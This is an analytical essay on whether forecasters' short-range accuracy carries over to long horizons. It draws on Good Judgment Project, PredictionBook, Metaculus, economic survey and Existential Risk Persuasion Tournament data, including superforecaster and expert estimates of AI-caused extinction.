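Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained people working alone were in its last week. Their lead over that group was almost the same at each stage, at 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. For horizons of up to a few months, forecasting further ahead lowered everyone's accuracy but did not close the gap.

The 300-day claim extends this to most of a year, but on thinner evidence. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so only a minority had a forecast 300 days ahead, and few could have had one at 400. Those long-running questions may also have been easier or harder than the rest, which would skew a comparison of one group at 300 days with another at 100.

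The claim also compares two groups, one of which had the benefit of elite teams, and doesn't cover how individuals rank within either. A threefold advantage within a year doesn't imply that superforecasters can forecast 30 years ahead as well as others forecast ten. Kokotajlo warns that the ratio might not hold for other kinds of question, because information goes out of date at different speeds. For example, a weather report is useful for days and knowledge of the climate for decades.

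The best evidence on individuals comes from Mellers and colleagues, who sorted the questions into short, medium and long ones and scored each person on each kind. The scores were positively correlated, and a single underlying factor explained a large share of the differences. People who did well on questions lasting weeks usually did well on those lasting many months. All of these questions were short-range, though, since the longest ran for only 14 months.

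### What predicts a forecaster's later accuracy?

Choosing forecasters by their scores requires many resolved questions, so researchers have looked for other signs of skill. Mellers and colleagues tested volunteers before each season. Accuracy correlated at about 0.22 with a combined measure of intelligence, at 0.22 with political knowledge and at 0.10 with open-mindedness. AI Impacts reports that a model combining test results, working conditions and behavior, such as time spent thinking and frequency of updates, correlated at 0.64 with accuracy. That is close to the 0.65 correlation between one year's scores and the next.

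Some of these predictors weakened as people gained experience. Scores on a pattern-recognition test had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues think practice may have let lower scorers catch up. A trait that identifies good forecasters at the start of a two-year tournament may therefore predict poorly who is best at the end.

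In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu looked for the same kinds of predictors in two seasons of data from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. They again found that skill was a fairly stable trait and that more intelligent people forecast better. In a 2021 talk on related work, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho ranked past accuracy above every other predictor, including intelligence, calibration and the habit of revising forecasts in small steps.

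Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures from over 20 papers and sorted them into five kinds. They list them roughly in order of how strongly they relate to skill:

1. Accuracy on questions that have resolved.
2. Agreement with the consensus of other forecasters.
3. Behavior, such as how often someone updates.
4. Results of psychological tests.
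5. Expertise, such as education, publications or self-rated knowledge.

Expertise comes last, which fits Tetlock's earlier finding that specialists did about as well as dilettantes. But that ranking comes from people answering mostly short-range questions on many topics, and proliferation experts did have an advantage in the 25-year study.

Raw accuracy is also a crude measure of skill, because some questions distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones better than others. A question that nearly everyone gets right is of little use for identifying the best. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each forecaster's ability together with how well each question makes this distinction. It can also account for the date of each forecast, which matters because forecasting a week before a question closes is easier than forecasting three months before.

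*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test meant to replace a months-long tournament. According to the paper's abstract, the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, while Telling the Future's account of the work, which Himmelstein led, gives more than 60%. Even the lower figure implies a correlation of about 0.77, which is higher than the correlation between consecutive years of the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, also look for ways to identify good forecasters sooner.

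### Professional economic forecasters

Economists have forecast growth and inflation in regular surveys since long before tournaments existed. Participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, answer the same questions every quarter.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2011), in *Are some forecasters really better than others?*, tested whether the survey's best forecasters were more skilled than their peers or only luckier, since someone will have the best record even in a group of equal ability. They used a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the actual data, to estimate how far apart the forecasters' records would be if all of them were equally good. They then compared this with the real records for growth and inflation one quarter and one year ahead. The best forecasters had done little better than the luckiest members of an equally skilled group would, although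 a small group of forecasters did very poorly.

The difference from the tournament results may be partly due to who was forecasting. Professional economists use much the same data and models, so they may vary less in skill than a crowd of volunteers. The survey also gives only 40 quarterly outcomes per variable in ten years, and forecasts a year ahead overlap, so one recession affects several of them. With so few independent outcomes, a test can easily miss a modest difference in skill.

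Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) improved the bootstrap method and did find lasting differences in performance among forecasters in the same US survey. Economists also applied the original test to probability forecasts, in which participants spread their probabilities over a range of possible growth or inflation rates, and got a different result than for single-number forecasts. One explanation they explored is that newcomers find the probability questions harder. The result for probability forecasts is relevant here because people who forecast AI usually give probabilities too.

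Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, studied the European Central Bank's version of the survey, which covers growth, inflation and unemployment. They also found systematic differences in accuracy, but some participants did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. The forecaster with the best record over a decade of steady growth might therefore not be the most accurate in a crisis.

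Rich and Tracy also found that performance was positively correlated across variables and horizons, so people who were relatively accurate at one horizon tended to be relatively accurate at another. This is the closest the economic surveys come to testing whether forecasters' ranking lasts as the horizon grows. But some correlation would appear even without lasting skill, because one surprise, such as a sudden recession, can cause errors in an economist's forecasts at several horizons.

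### A longer record is not a longer horizon

Someone who became a superforecaster in 2012 and was still among the best in 2015 had stayed unusually accurate for three years. But the questions they answered in 2015 also closed within about a year. The year-to-year correlation shows that forecasting skill lasts, but it can't show whether the same skill works on questions that take ten years to resolve.

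Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that organizers can't simply repeat this selection process with longer questions. With ten-year questions, they would need a decade to identify their first superforecasters and another to learn whether those people could do as well again.

AI Impacts sees one reason to hope that the project's findings carry over to AI. Geopolitics covers very different subjects, and people who were accurate on some were usually accurate on others. That is good evidence of skill across topics within a year. For horizons of several years, there is little evidence beyond the comparison of short-term and long-term questions in *Expert Political Judgment*.

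## How does accuracy change as questions reach further ahead?

The Good Judgment Project's questions closed within about a year, but two hobbyist websites let people forecast much further ahead. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, anyone can write a question, forecast on it and judge the outcome. On Metaculus, which started in 2015, moderators settle each question against written criteria. Forecasters don't bet money on either site. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of forecasts from each.

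Charles Dillon's 2021 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that PredictionBook forecasts with horizons of more than five years had a better average Brier score (0.140) than those with horizons of less than a year (0.162). The difference doesn't show that people predict better at longer range, because they ask different questions about the distant future, and those questions are easier to score well on.

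### Why long questions can look easier

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about the next year and 100 about the next ten years. Forty of the one-year events happen. The forecaster gives half of these events a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance, and the events in each half happen at the rate forecast. Only 10 of the ten-year events happen, because most are unlikely, such as coups and bans. The forecaster cannot tell which of these are more likely than others and gives each one a 10% chance.

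| Questions | Events that happened | Forecaster's Brier score | Score from always stating the event rate | Improvement on the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 40% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 38% |
| Ten years ahead | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | None |

The forecaster scores better on the ten-year questions, despite knowing nothing about them except how often such events happen. All of the forecaster's skill is on the one-year questions, but this is visible only when each score is compared with the score from always forecasting the event rate.

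A question's subject affects scores as much as the event rate does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested automated forecasting systems on questions from several sources, with horizons from a week to five months. Its best system scored 90.7 on questions from the prediction market Manifold and 49.6, about the same as chance, on questions about financial prices. If a platform's long questions came mostly from one of these sources and its short ones from the other, the difference in subject would look like a large effect of horizon in the platform's averages.

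In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav suspects that people on PredictionBook tend to ask long-range questions about population or the climate, which scientists can model, and short-range ones about markets and elections, which are harder to predict. Some systems are also easier to predict in the long run than in the short run. A double pendulum swings chaotically, so its position one second from now is hard to guess, but an hour from now it will be hanging straight down.

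### The PredictionBook and Metaculus data

To separate the effect of horizon from the mix of questions, niplav compared accuracy in three ways. The first pooled the forecasts from all questions. The second averaged the forecasts on each question and compared long-running questions with short ones. The third checked, within each question, whether early forecasts were worse than late ones. A positive number in the last three rows of the table means that accuracy falls as the horizon grows.

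| | PredictionBook | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | about 44,000 | about 48,000 |
| Questions | 13,356 | 557 |
| Longest horizon | just over 10 years | just under 4 years |
| Correlation of Brier score with horizon, all forecasts | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of Brier score with horizon, between questions | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Change in Brier score per extra day, within a question | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |

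The pooled correlations are close to zero and have opposite signs. Longer questions got slightly better scores on both Metaculus and PredictionBook, though the Metaculus result could easily be chance. Within a question, earlier forecasts were worse on both sites. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears inside every group can vanish or reverse in the pooled data. PredictionBook's long questions were easy enough to hide the within-question trend.

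The within-question slopes show the direction of the effect but not its size. A slope of 0.003 per day would add 1.1 to the Brier score over a year, but the score cannot exceed 1. The steep slopes probably come from questions that were open for only a few weeks, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the change over a year. The PredictionBook slope excludes questions with fewer than ten forecasts because including them gave a meaningless result.

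Most of the data are short-range. Half of the forecasts on each site had a horizon of about four months or less, and three quarters had a horizon of less than a year. The Metaculus forecasts are readings of the site's community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so they contain no information about individual forecasters.

niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than a constant 50%, by fitting curves that rise towards a Brier score of 0.25. With one kind of curve, Metaculus forecasts reached that point after 3.6 years and PredictionBook forecasts after 18. With another, they took 75 days and less than one day. The two curves fit the data almost equally well. Like the 50-year and 100-year projections from Tetlock's study, these estimates depend mostly on the shape of the curve.

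Dillon's study covers 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people. For each horizon, he also calculated the score these forecasts would have earned if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. This score is lower when people give more extreme probabilities.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
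| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The difference hardly changes. Nearly all of the improvement at long horizons comes from people giving more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones, as the made-up example would lead us to expect. The mix of people doesn't explain the improvement, because the shares of forecasts from novices and regulars were similar at every horizon.

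The Metaculus figures in the same study show the opposite pattern. Across 798 questions, the community prediction scored 0.151 when less than a year remained, 0.167 at one to two years and 0.169 beyond that. Many of these questions appear in more than one time range, so the comparison partly follows the same questions over time and is less affected by differences in the mix of questions.

### Things happen less often than forecasters expect

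On both sites, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap grew with the horizon. Dillon fitted a correction for each horizon, using people with at least 25 forecasts. The corrections lower a 90% forecast to about 83% for horizons under a year and about 66% for horizons over five years. They lower a 50% forecast to 45% and 32%, respectively. The corrections show the direction of the error, but Dillon warns against applying the numbers directly because they did not calibrate a second set of forecasts well at the longer horizons.

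He suggests the cause is neglect of base rates. Most PredictionBook questions are about whether some particular thing will happen, and a plausible story about a distant event makes people reluctant to give it a very low probability.

The way the two analyses measure horizon could produce part of the same pattern. niplav counted the days from each forecast to the day a user judged the question, not to its deadline, and Dillon adapted niplav's code. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any time but can usually resolve "no" only at the end. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 40% chance to each of 100 events happening within five years, and eight of them happen each year. In the first four years, 32 questions resolve, all "yes". In the fifth year, the other 68 resolve, but only eight (about 12%) are "yes". Sorting the forecasts by time to resolution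 would make these perfectly calibrated forecasters appear to badly overestimate events five years away. Sorting by deadline would remove the effect.

### Do experienced forecasters keep their lead?

People who made more forecasts on PredictionBook had better scores. Those who made only one averaged 0.245, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, while the 76 people who made more than 100 averaged 0.153. The average horizon was 300 to 350 days in every group, so the experienced forecasters did not score better by choosing nearer questions.

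But the lead disappears when forecasters are compared on the same questions. Dillon found that the first 50 forecasts by each person with more than 100 averaged 0.153, while all forecasters on those questions averaged 0.147. On the experienced forecasters' last 50, both averages were 0.156. The others may have had an advantage, because PredictionBook shows every forecast and question writers usually answer first. Even so, much of the raw gap between 0.245 and 0.153 must come from which questions people chose.

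Dillon did not publish Brier scores broken down by both experience and horizon, so his study cannot show whether the experienced group stayed more accurate at longer horizons. He did compare calibration on forecasts more than a year ahead, where all the groups overestimated the chance that events would happen. People with four or fewer forecasts made the largest errors, especially when they gave an event more than a 60% chance, but they contributed only 233 forecasts, compared with about 4,500 from the most experienced group. Experience seems to have reduced these errors without eliminating them.

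The Good Judgment Project has better data on skilled forecasters. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth annual report that plots discrimination against the time left until a question closes. At 375 days, regular forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well at 375 days as at 125.

The mix of questions may explain the flat stretch in the superforecasters' curve. It is less likely to explain their lead over the other group, because at any given horizon both groups were forecasting from much the same pool of questions. That lead lasted to the longest horizon in the data. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the Open Philanthropy review, says an extrapolation of the chart is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" at longer horizons, but adds that nobody can know from these data.

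### A million forecasts on four platforms

The largest study of forecasting platforms appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. A team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus, according to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University*. The forecasts covered twelve subjects over a decade and looked from hours to years ahead. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

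An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, makes a stronger claim about horizon. Its abstract reports that calibration "emerges early, when information is scarce", and suggests that people can know more about the future, and sooner, than many assume. The published abstract omits that sentence and adds that closer analysis found consistent over- or underestimation in some important areas.

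Blizovsky reports that the platforms overestimated the chance of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the subjects are pooled, so a platform can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a particular subject. A platform's probability for a technological milestone is probably somewhat too high.

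The overall result is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a crowd that always gave the base rate would be perfectly calibrated at any horizon. The forecasts come from crowds, so they don't show whether the best individual forecasters remain the best at longer horizons.

At long range, traders in prediction markets also have little incentive to correct a price, even when they know it is wrong. Suppose an event has almost no chance of happening by 2050, but its contract trades at 10 cents on the dollar. A trader can buy the opposite contract for 90 cents and collect a dollar in 2050, but that is a return of less than half a percent a year. Hardly anyone will tie up money for that, so the price stays at 10 cents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives this as the reason prediction markets perform poorly on questions decades away, and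 *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying traders interest in the meantime. The same paper cites more favorable evidence for markets at shorter horizons. In five US presidential elections, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than 74% of 964 polls, and the markets clearly beat the polls more than 100 days before the vote.

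### Steady optimism or lost information

Forecasters who overestimate technology or assign too much probability to unlikely events make consistent errors in one direction. Forecasters can also fail at long range because they have no useful information about events so far ahead. A bad average score doesn't distinguish between these two problems, but only the consistent errors can be corrected.

For forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth, the average squared error splits into two parts:

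average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a forecaster's growth predictions are 0.8 percentage points too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.0. The average squared error is 0.64 + 1.00 = 1.64. A simple statistical model with no bias and an error standard deviation of 1.2 does better, at 1.44. But subtracting 0.8 from each of the forecaster's predictions lowers their average squared error to 1.00, which is better than the model's. This correction wouldn't help a forecaster whose only problem was a lack of information, because their errors would average zero.

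Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) seems to have had the first kind of trouble. In *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, Dixon (2026) compared its forecasts from 1992 to 2023, with horizons of up to ten years, with those of several simple models. The inflation forecasts had no significant bias and beat the models at nearly all horizons. The growth forecasts were too high, increasingly so at longer horizons. They beat the models at short and medium range but did worse than them beyond about five years, close to the point where the over-prediction becomes statistically significant.

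Economic crises might explain the institute's long-range errors, since nobody forecast the 2008 crash or the pandemic years ahead. When Dixon left out the major crisis years, one of the more elaborate models lost its advantage over the institute, but a simpler model that predicts growth only from its own past values kept it. Dixon concludes that the institute's errors may reflect "systematic optimism" and suggests correcting the bias separately for each forecast horizon.

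This is one of the few documented cases in which a short-range lead reversed at longer range. The lead was one institution's over statistical models, not over other people. The period from 1992 to 2023 also contains only three ten-year spans that do not overlap, so the long-range result rests on few independent outcomes. Still, it shows how a reversal could happen among people. If all forecasters were equally optimistic, their ranking would stay the same across horizons. If some were more optimistic than others, the less optimistic would rank higher on long-range questions, even when others knew more about which outcomes were likely. On one-year questions, where the bias is small, knowledge would count for more and the ranking could be different.

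### Looking back at forecasts of ten years or more

To avoid waiting for new long-range forecasts to resolve, Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of old ones, mostly about technology. He found a few, including Albright (2002), Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018). Studies of this kind usually report how many forecasts came true. Muehlhauser decided that he could learn little from them, for reasons that apply to nearly any hit rate for old predictions.

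Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 a group predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Whether this was right depends on whether a chess computer counts, or a program that can only pass an IQ test. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming judges in advance. For a Metaculus question on whether a claimed new nuclear reaction would prove effective by the end of 2018, two named people would decide the answer, and three physicists would settle any disagreement.

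Precise forecasts can still be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and older.

Evaluators also have to choose how close a forecast must come to count as correct. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was off by less than 3%. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overstated the rise by about a quarter. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether it succeeded.

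Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. And without a baseline, such as a poll of educated non-specialists or an extension of the existing trend, a high hit rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the model convincing.

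Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up that focused on long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018), but its scoring method created a new problem. Mullins treated each forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen, so an evaluator could count it as approximately right if the date was close. This suits a prediction that a device will be on sale by 1990, but it poorly suits a forecast that some number will be at a certain level in 2000 or that a change will not happen. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, though others could reuse the collection of forecasts.

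For deciding whom to believe, the worst gap in these collections is that competing forecasters seldom answered the same questions. The studies also had no plan to check the answers later, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard. We therefore could not tell from a hit rate of 40% or 80% for 1960s technology forecasts whether the people who did well on the near future also did well on the distant one.

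Muehlhauser is also unsure how far even good historical studies apply to people who forecast now. His colleagues know Tetlock's results, start from base rates and have practised calibration, which the experts Tetlock recruited in the 1980s had probably not done, so there is reason to expect better accuracy today. But Tetlock chose his questions carefully, while staff at a grantmaking foundation write theirs quickly, often about things that have never happened before.

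A tournament that Metaculus ran with the data publisher Our World in Data avoids several of these problems. Metaculus' *forecasting our world in data the next 100 years* describes how the organisers picked key measures of human progress and asked for forecasts of them 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Because the measures are the same at every horizon, differences in accuracy can't come from people asking easier questions about the distant future. Only the one-year and three-year questions, both short-range, can have resolved so far. The ten-year questions resolve in the 2030s and would give the first test of whether the same forecasters stay ahead at long range.

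## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people short-range, medium-range and long-range questions. It has scored the short-range forecasts but not yet the long-range ones, which extend to 2100.

### How the tournament worked

Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. Clancy (2023) writes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the experts typically worked on the risks in question at universities, research labs or think tanks. The institute counts 172 questions and Clancy counts 59, probably because many questions asked for separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

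Participants went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online groups of superforecasters, and experts joined groups of experts. After discussion they could revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and revised again.
4. The merged groups saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and made their last revisions.

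The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for questions about 2050 or 2100, so they rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's answers. They also offered bonuses for persuasive arguments.

People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and many left before the end. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, which would leave about 65 superforecasters and 44 experts. Another comment quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts who signed up had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried about it than a random sample of specialists would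 have been.

### How far apart the two groups were

The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, with two pandemic questions that Clancy reports.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
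| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every event, by a factor of two or three for disasters that most people would survive and six or more for extinction. The groups disagreed least about nuclear war and, in percentage points, most about AI.

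Clancy used the forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the risk of bringing engineered pandemics closer. He estimated that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of current welfare should not speed up science if the experts are right, whereas only someone who valued the distant future enormously would hesitate if the superforecasters are right. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he wrote before the institute had published any evidence on the two groups' accuracy in this tournament.

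Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

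Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would also show that pattern, giving ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters had just as little to fear from being wrong about 2100, so the same suspicion applies to their very low estimates.

Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects, and a third suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. But better conversation might not have helped much. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a later project in which 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. By the end they understood each other's arguments but had barely converged.

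### Scores on the first 38 questions

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 38 questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI that had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the main gaps in standard deviations and shows how far each would move a participant who started at the median, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

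| Comparison | Gap | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | 50th to 57th percentile |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | 1.82 | 50th to 3rd percentile |
| Median of all participants' forecasts against a typical individual | about 1 | 50th to 84th percentile |

Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison includes experts' forecasts only on questions in their own field.

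The tie gives some reason to doubt the claim that groups keep their lead. The superforecasters had no measurable advantage over specialists on mostly technical subjects, even though they were forecasting over horizons not much longer than the ones they were used to.

Both groups were far more accurate than the public, so skill, effort or knowledge made a difference. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On such questions, even a thoughtful forecaster has little room to beat the rules and can easily do worse by expecting something to happen.

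Taking the median of all the short-range forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap in accuracy between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Why experts did better on AI and only tied overall

Four of the resolved questions were about what AI systems could do. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

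| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, superforecasters more than experts. Experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters also underestimated AI progress the most in a later period.

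A lead on four of the 38 questions can easily disappear in the overall average. If the experts were half a standard deviation ahead on each of the four, an average deficit of only 0.06 standard deviations on the other 34 would cancel that lead.

The climate questions show where they could have lost ground. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further out:

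| Question | Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, millions of tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. AI experts may have known things about language models that the superforecasters didn't, such as how steadily scores were rising as models grew. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the one that changed quickly. The second explanation accounts for both tables, while the first accounts only for the AI results. They could both be true, since the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people.

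The experts' lead on the benchmarks would be a reason to trust their view of 2100 only if it came from knowledge of AI. If they merely expected more from technology in general, their lead came from a bias that happened to fit the period.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose forecasts for the century were more credible. It ranked participants by their scores on the resolved questions, divided them into quarters from least to most accurate, and compared each quarter's median estimate of each risk by 2100. Short-range accuracy was not consistently associated with higher or lower estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

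The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk than everyone else. Someone who trusted only that group would therefore have no reliable reason to raise or lower their own estimate, even if short-range skill carries over perfectly to the long range. This weakens the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction to the experts' 3%. That argument relies on superforecasters having better short-range records, but in this tournament they did not.

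The near-zero correlations for different risks are also not fully independent of each other, because participants who gave a high estimate for AI usually gave high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too.

### Beliefs about 2100 are not accuracy about 2100

The result doesn't show whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy, because nobody has a long-range score yet. The institute correlated short-range accuracy with how high people's risk estimates were, and a high estimate may turn out to be accurate or inaccurate.

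The correlation can be zero even if skill carries over. Suppose eight people forecast some risk by 2100, and 5% is the best estimate anyone could make from the available evidence.

| Short-range record | Estimates of the risk | Median | Average distance from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four accurate forecasters | 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Four inaccurate forecasters | 1%, 2%, 8%, 9% | 5% | 3.5 points |

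The accurate forecasters are much closer to the best estimate. But the inaccurate ones miss in both directions, so the medians are equal and the correlation between accuracy and the size of the estimate is zero. A correlation can only detect whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates than the others. Comparing the spread of estimates within each quarter of the accuracy ranking would show whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than the others do.

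A strong correlation could also have misled readers. If the accurate forecasters had all said 1% and the inaccurate ones 10%, many readers would have taken this as proof that the risk is low. But the accurate forecasters might have scored well by expecting little to change. The success of the no-change rule suggests that this habit was useful on these questions, but it could make forecasters badly wrong about a century in which a great deal changes. The lack of correlation is mild evidence that this habit wasn't the main reason some forecasters scored better than others.

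### Why a real link might not show up

Even as a test of whether accurate forecasters lean one way, the study was weak. If either of two quantities is measured with a lot of noise, the correlation between them shrinks towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ is the reliability of the accuracy scores and R₂ is the reliability of the risk estimates.

With the Good Judgment Project's mix of people and questions, 38 questions would give a reliability of about 0.70. XPT participants were probably more alike in skill, since half of them were superforecasters and the rest were specialists who had volunteered for months of forecasting. If their skill varied half as much, its variance would be a quarter as large, and the reliability would fall to about 0.37. It would be lower still if most of the 38 questions barely separated good forecasters from bad ones, as happens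 with questions about unlikely events that didn't occur.

The risk estimates are also noisy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, because most evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, when it surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute replied with a plausible guess that the effect was smaller for tournament participants, since experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

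If the reliability of the risk estimates was 0.6, an assumption with no data behind it, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.14. Chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction among 169 people, and up to 0.19 among the 109 or so who finished, so the study would probably have missed a link of that size. It probably would have caught a true correlation of 0.6, which would appear as about 0.28. On these assumptions, the result is evidence against a strong tendency for better forecasters to be either more worried or less worried, but it provides little evidence about a modest one.

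Combining subjects into one accuracy score could also hide a link. The group that made better short-range forecasts about AI was also more worried about it. On green technology, experts did worse than superforecasters. A forecaster who expects all technology to move fast would have scored well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones, so their overall score would look ordinary. Separate correlations for each subject might differ from the pooled one, though the AI correlation would be very uncertain because it would rest on four questions that share a cause.

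More resolved questions would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't help with the problem Karger raised about exponential curves, that people who disagree about 2100 may hardly disagree about the next few years. The tournament report found that the participants most and least concerned about AI risk largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators.

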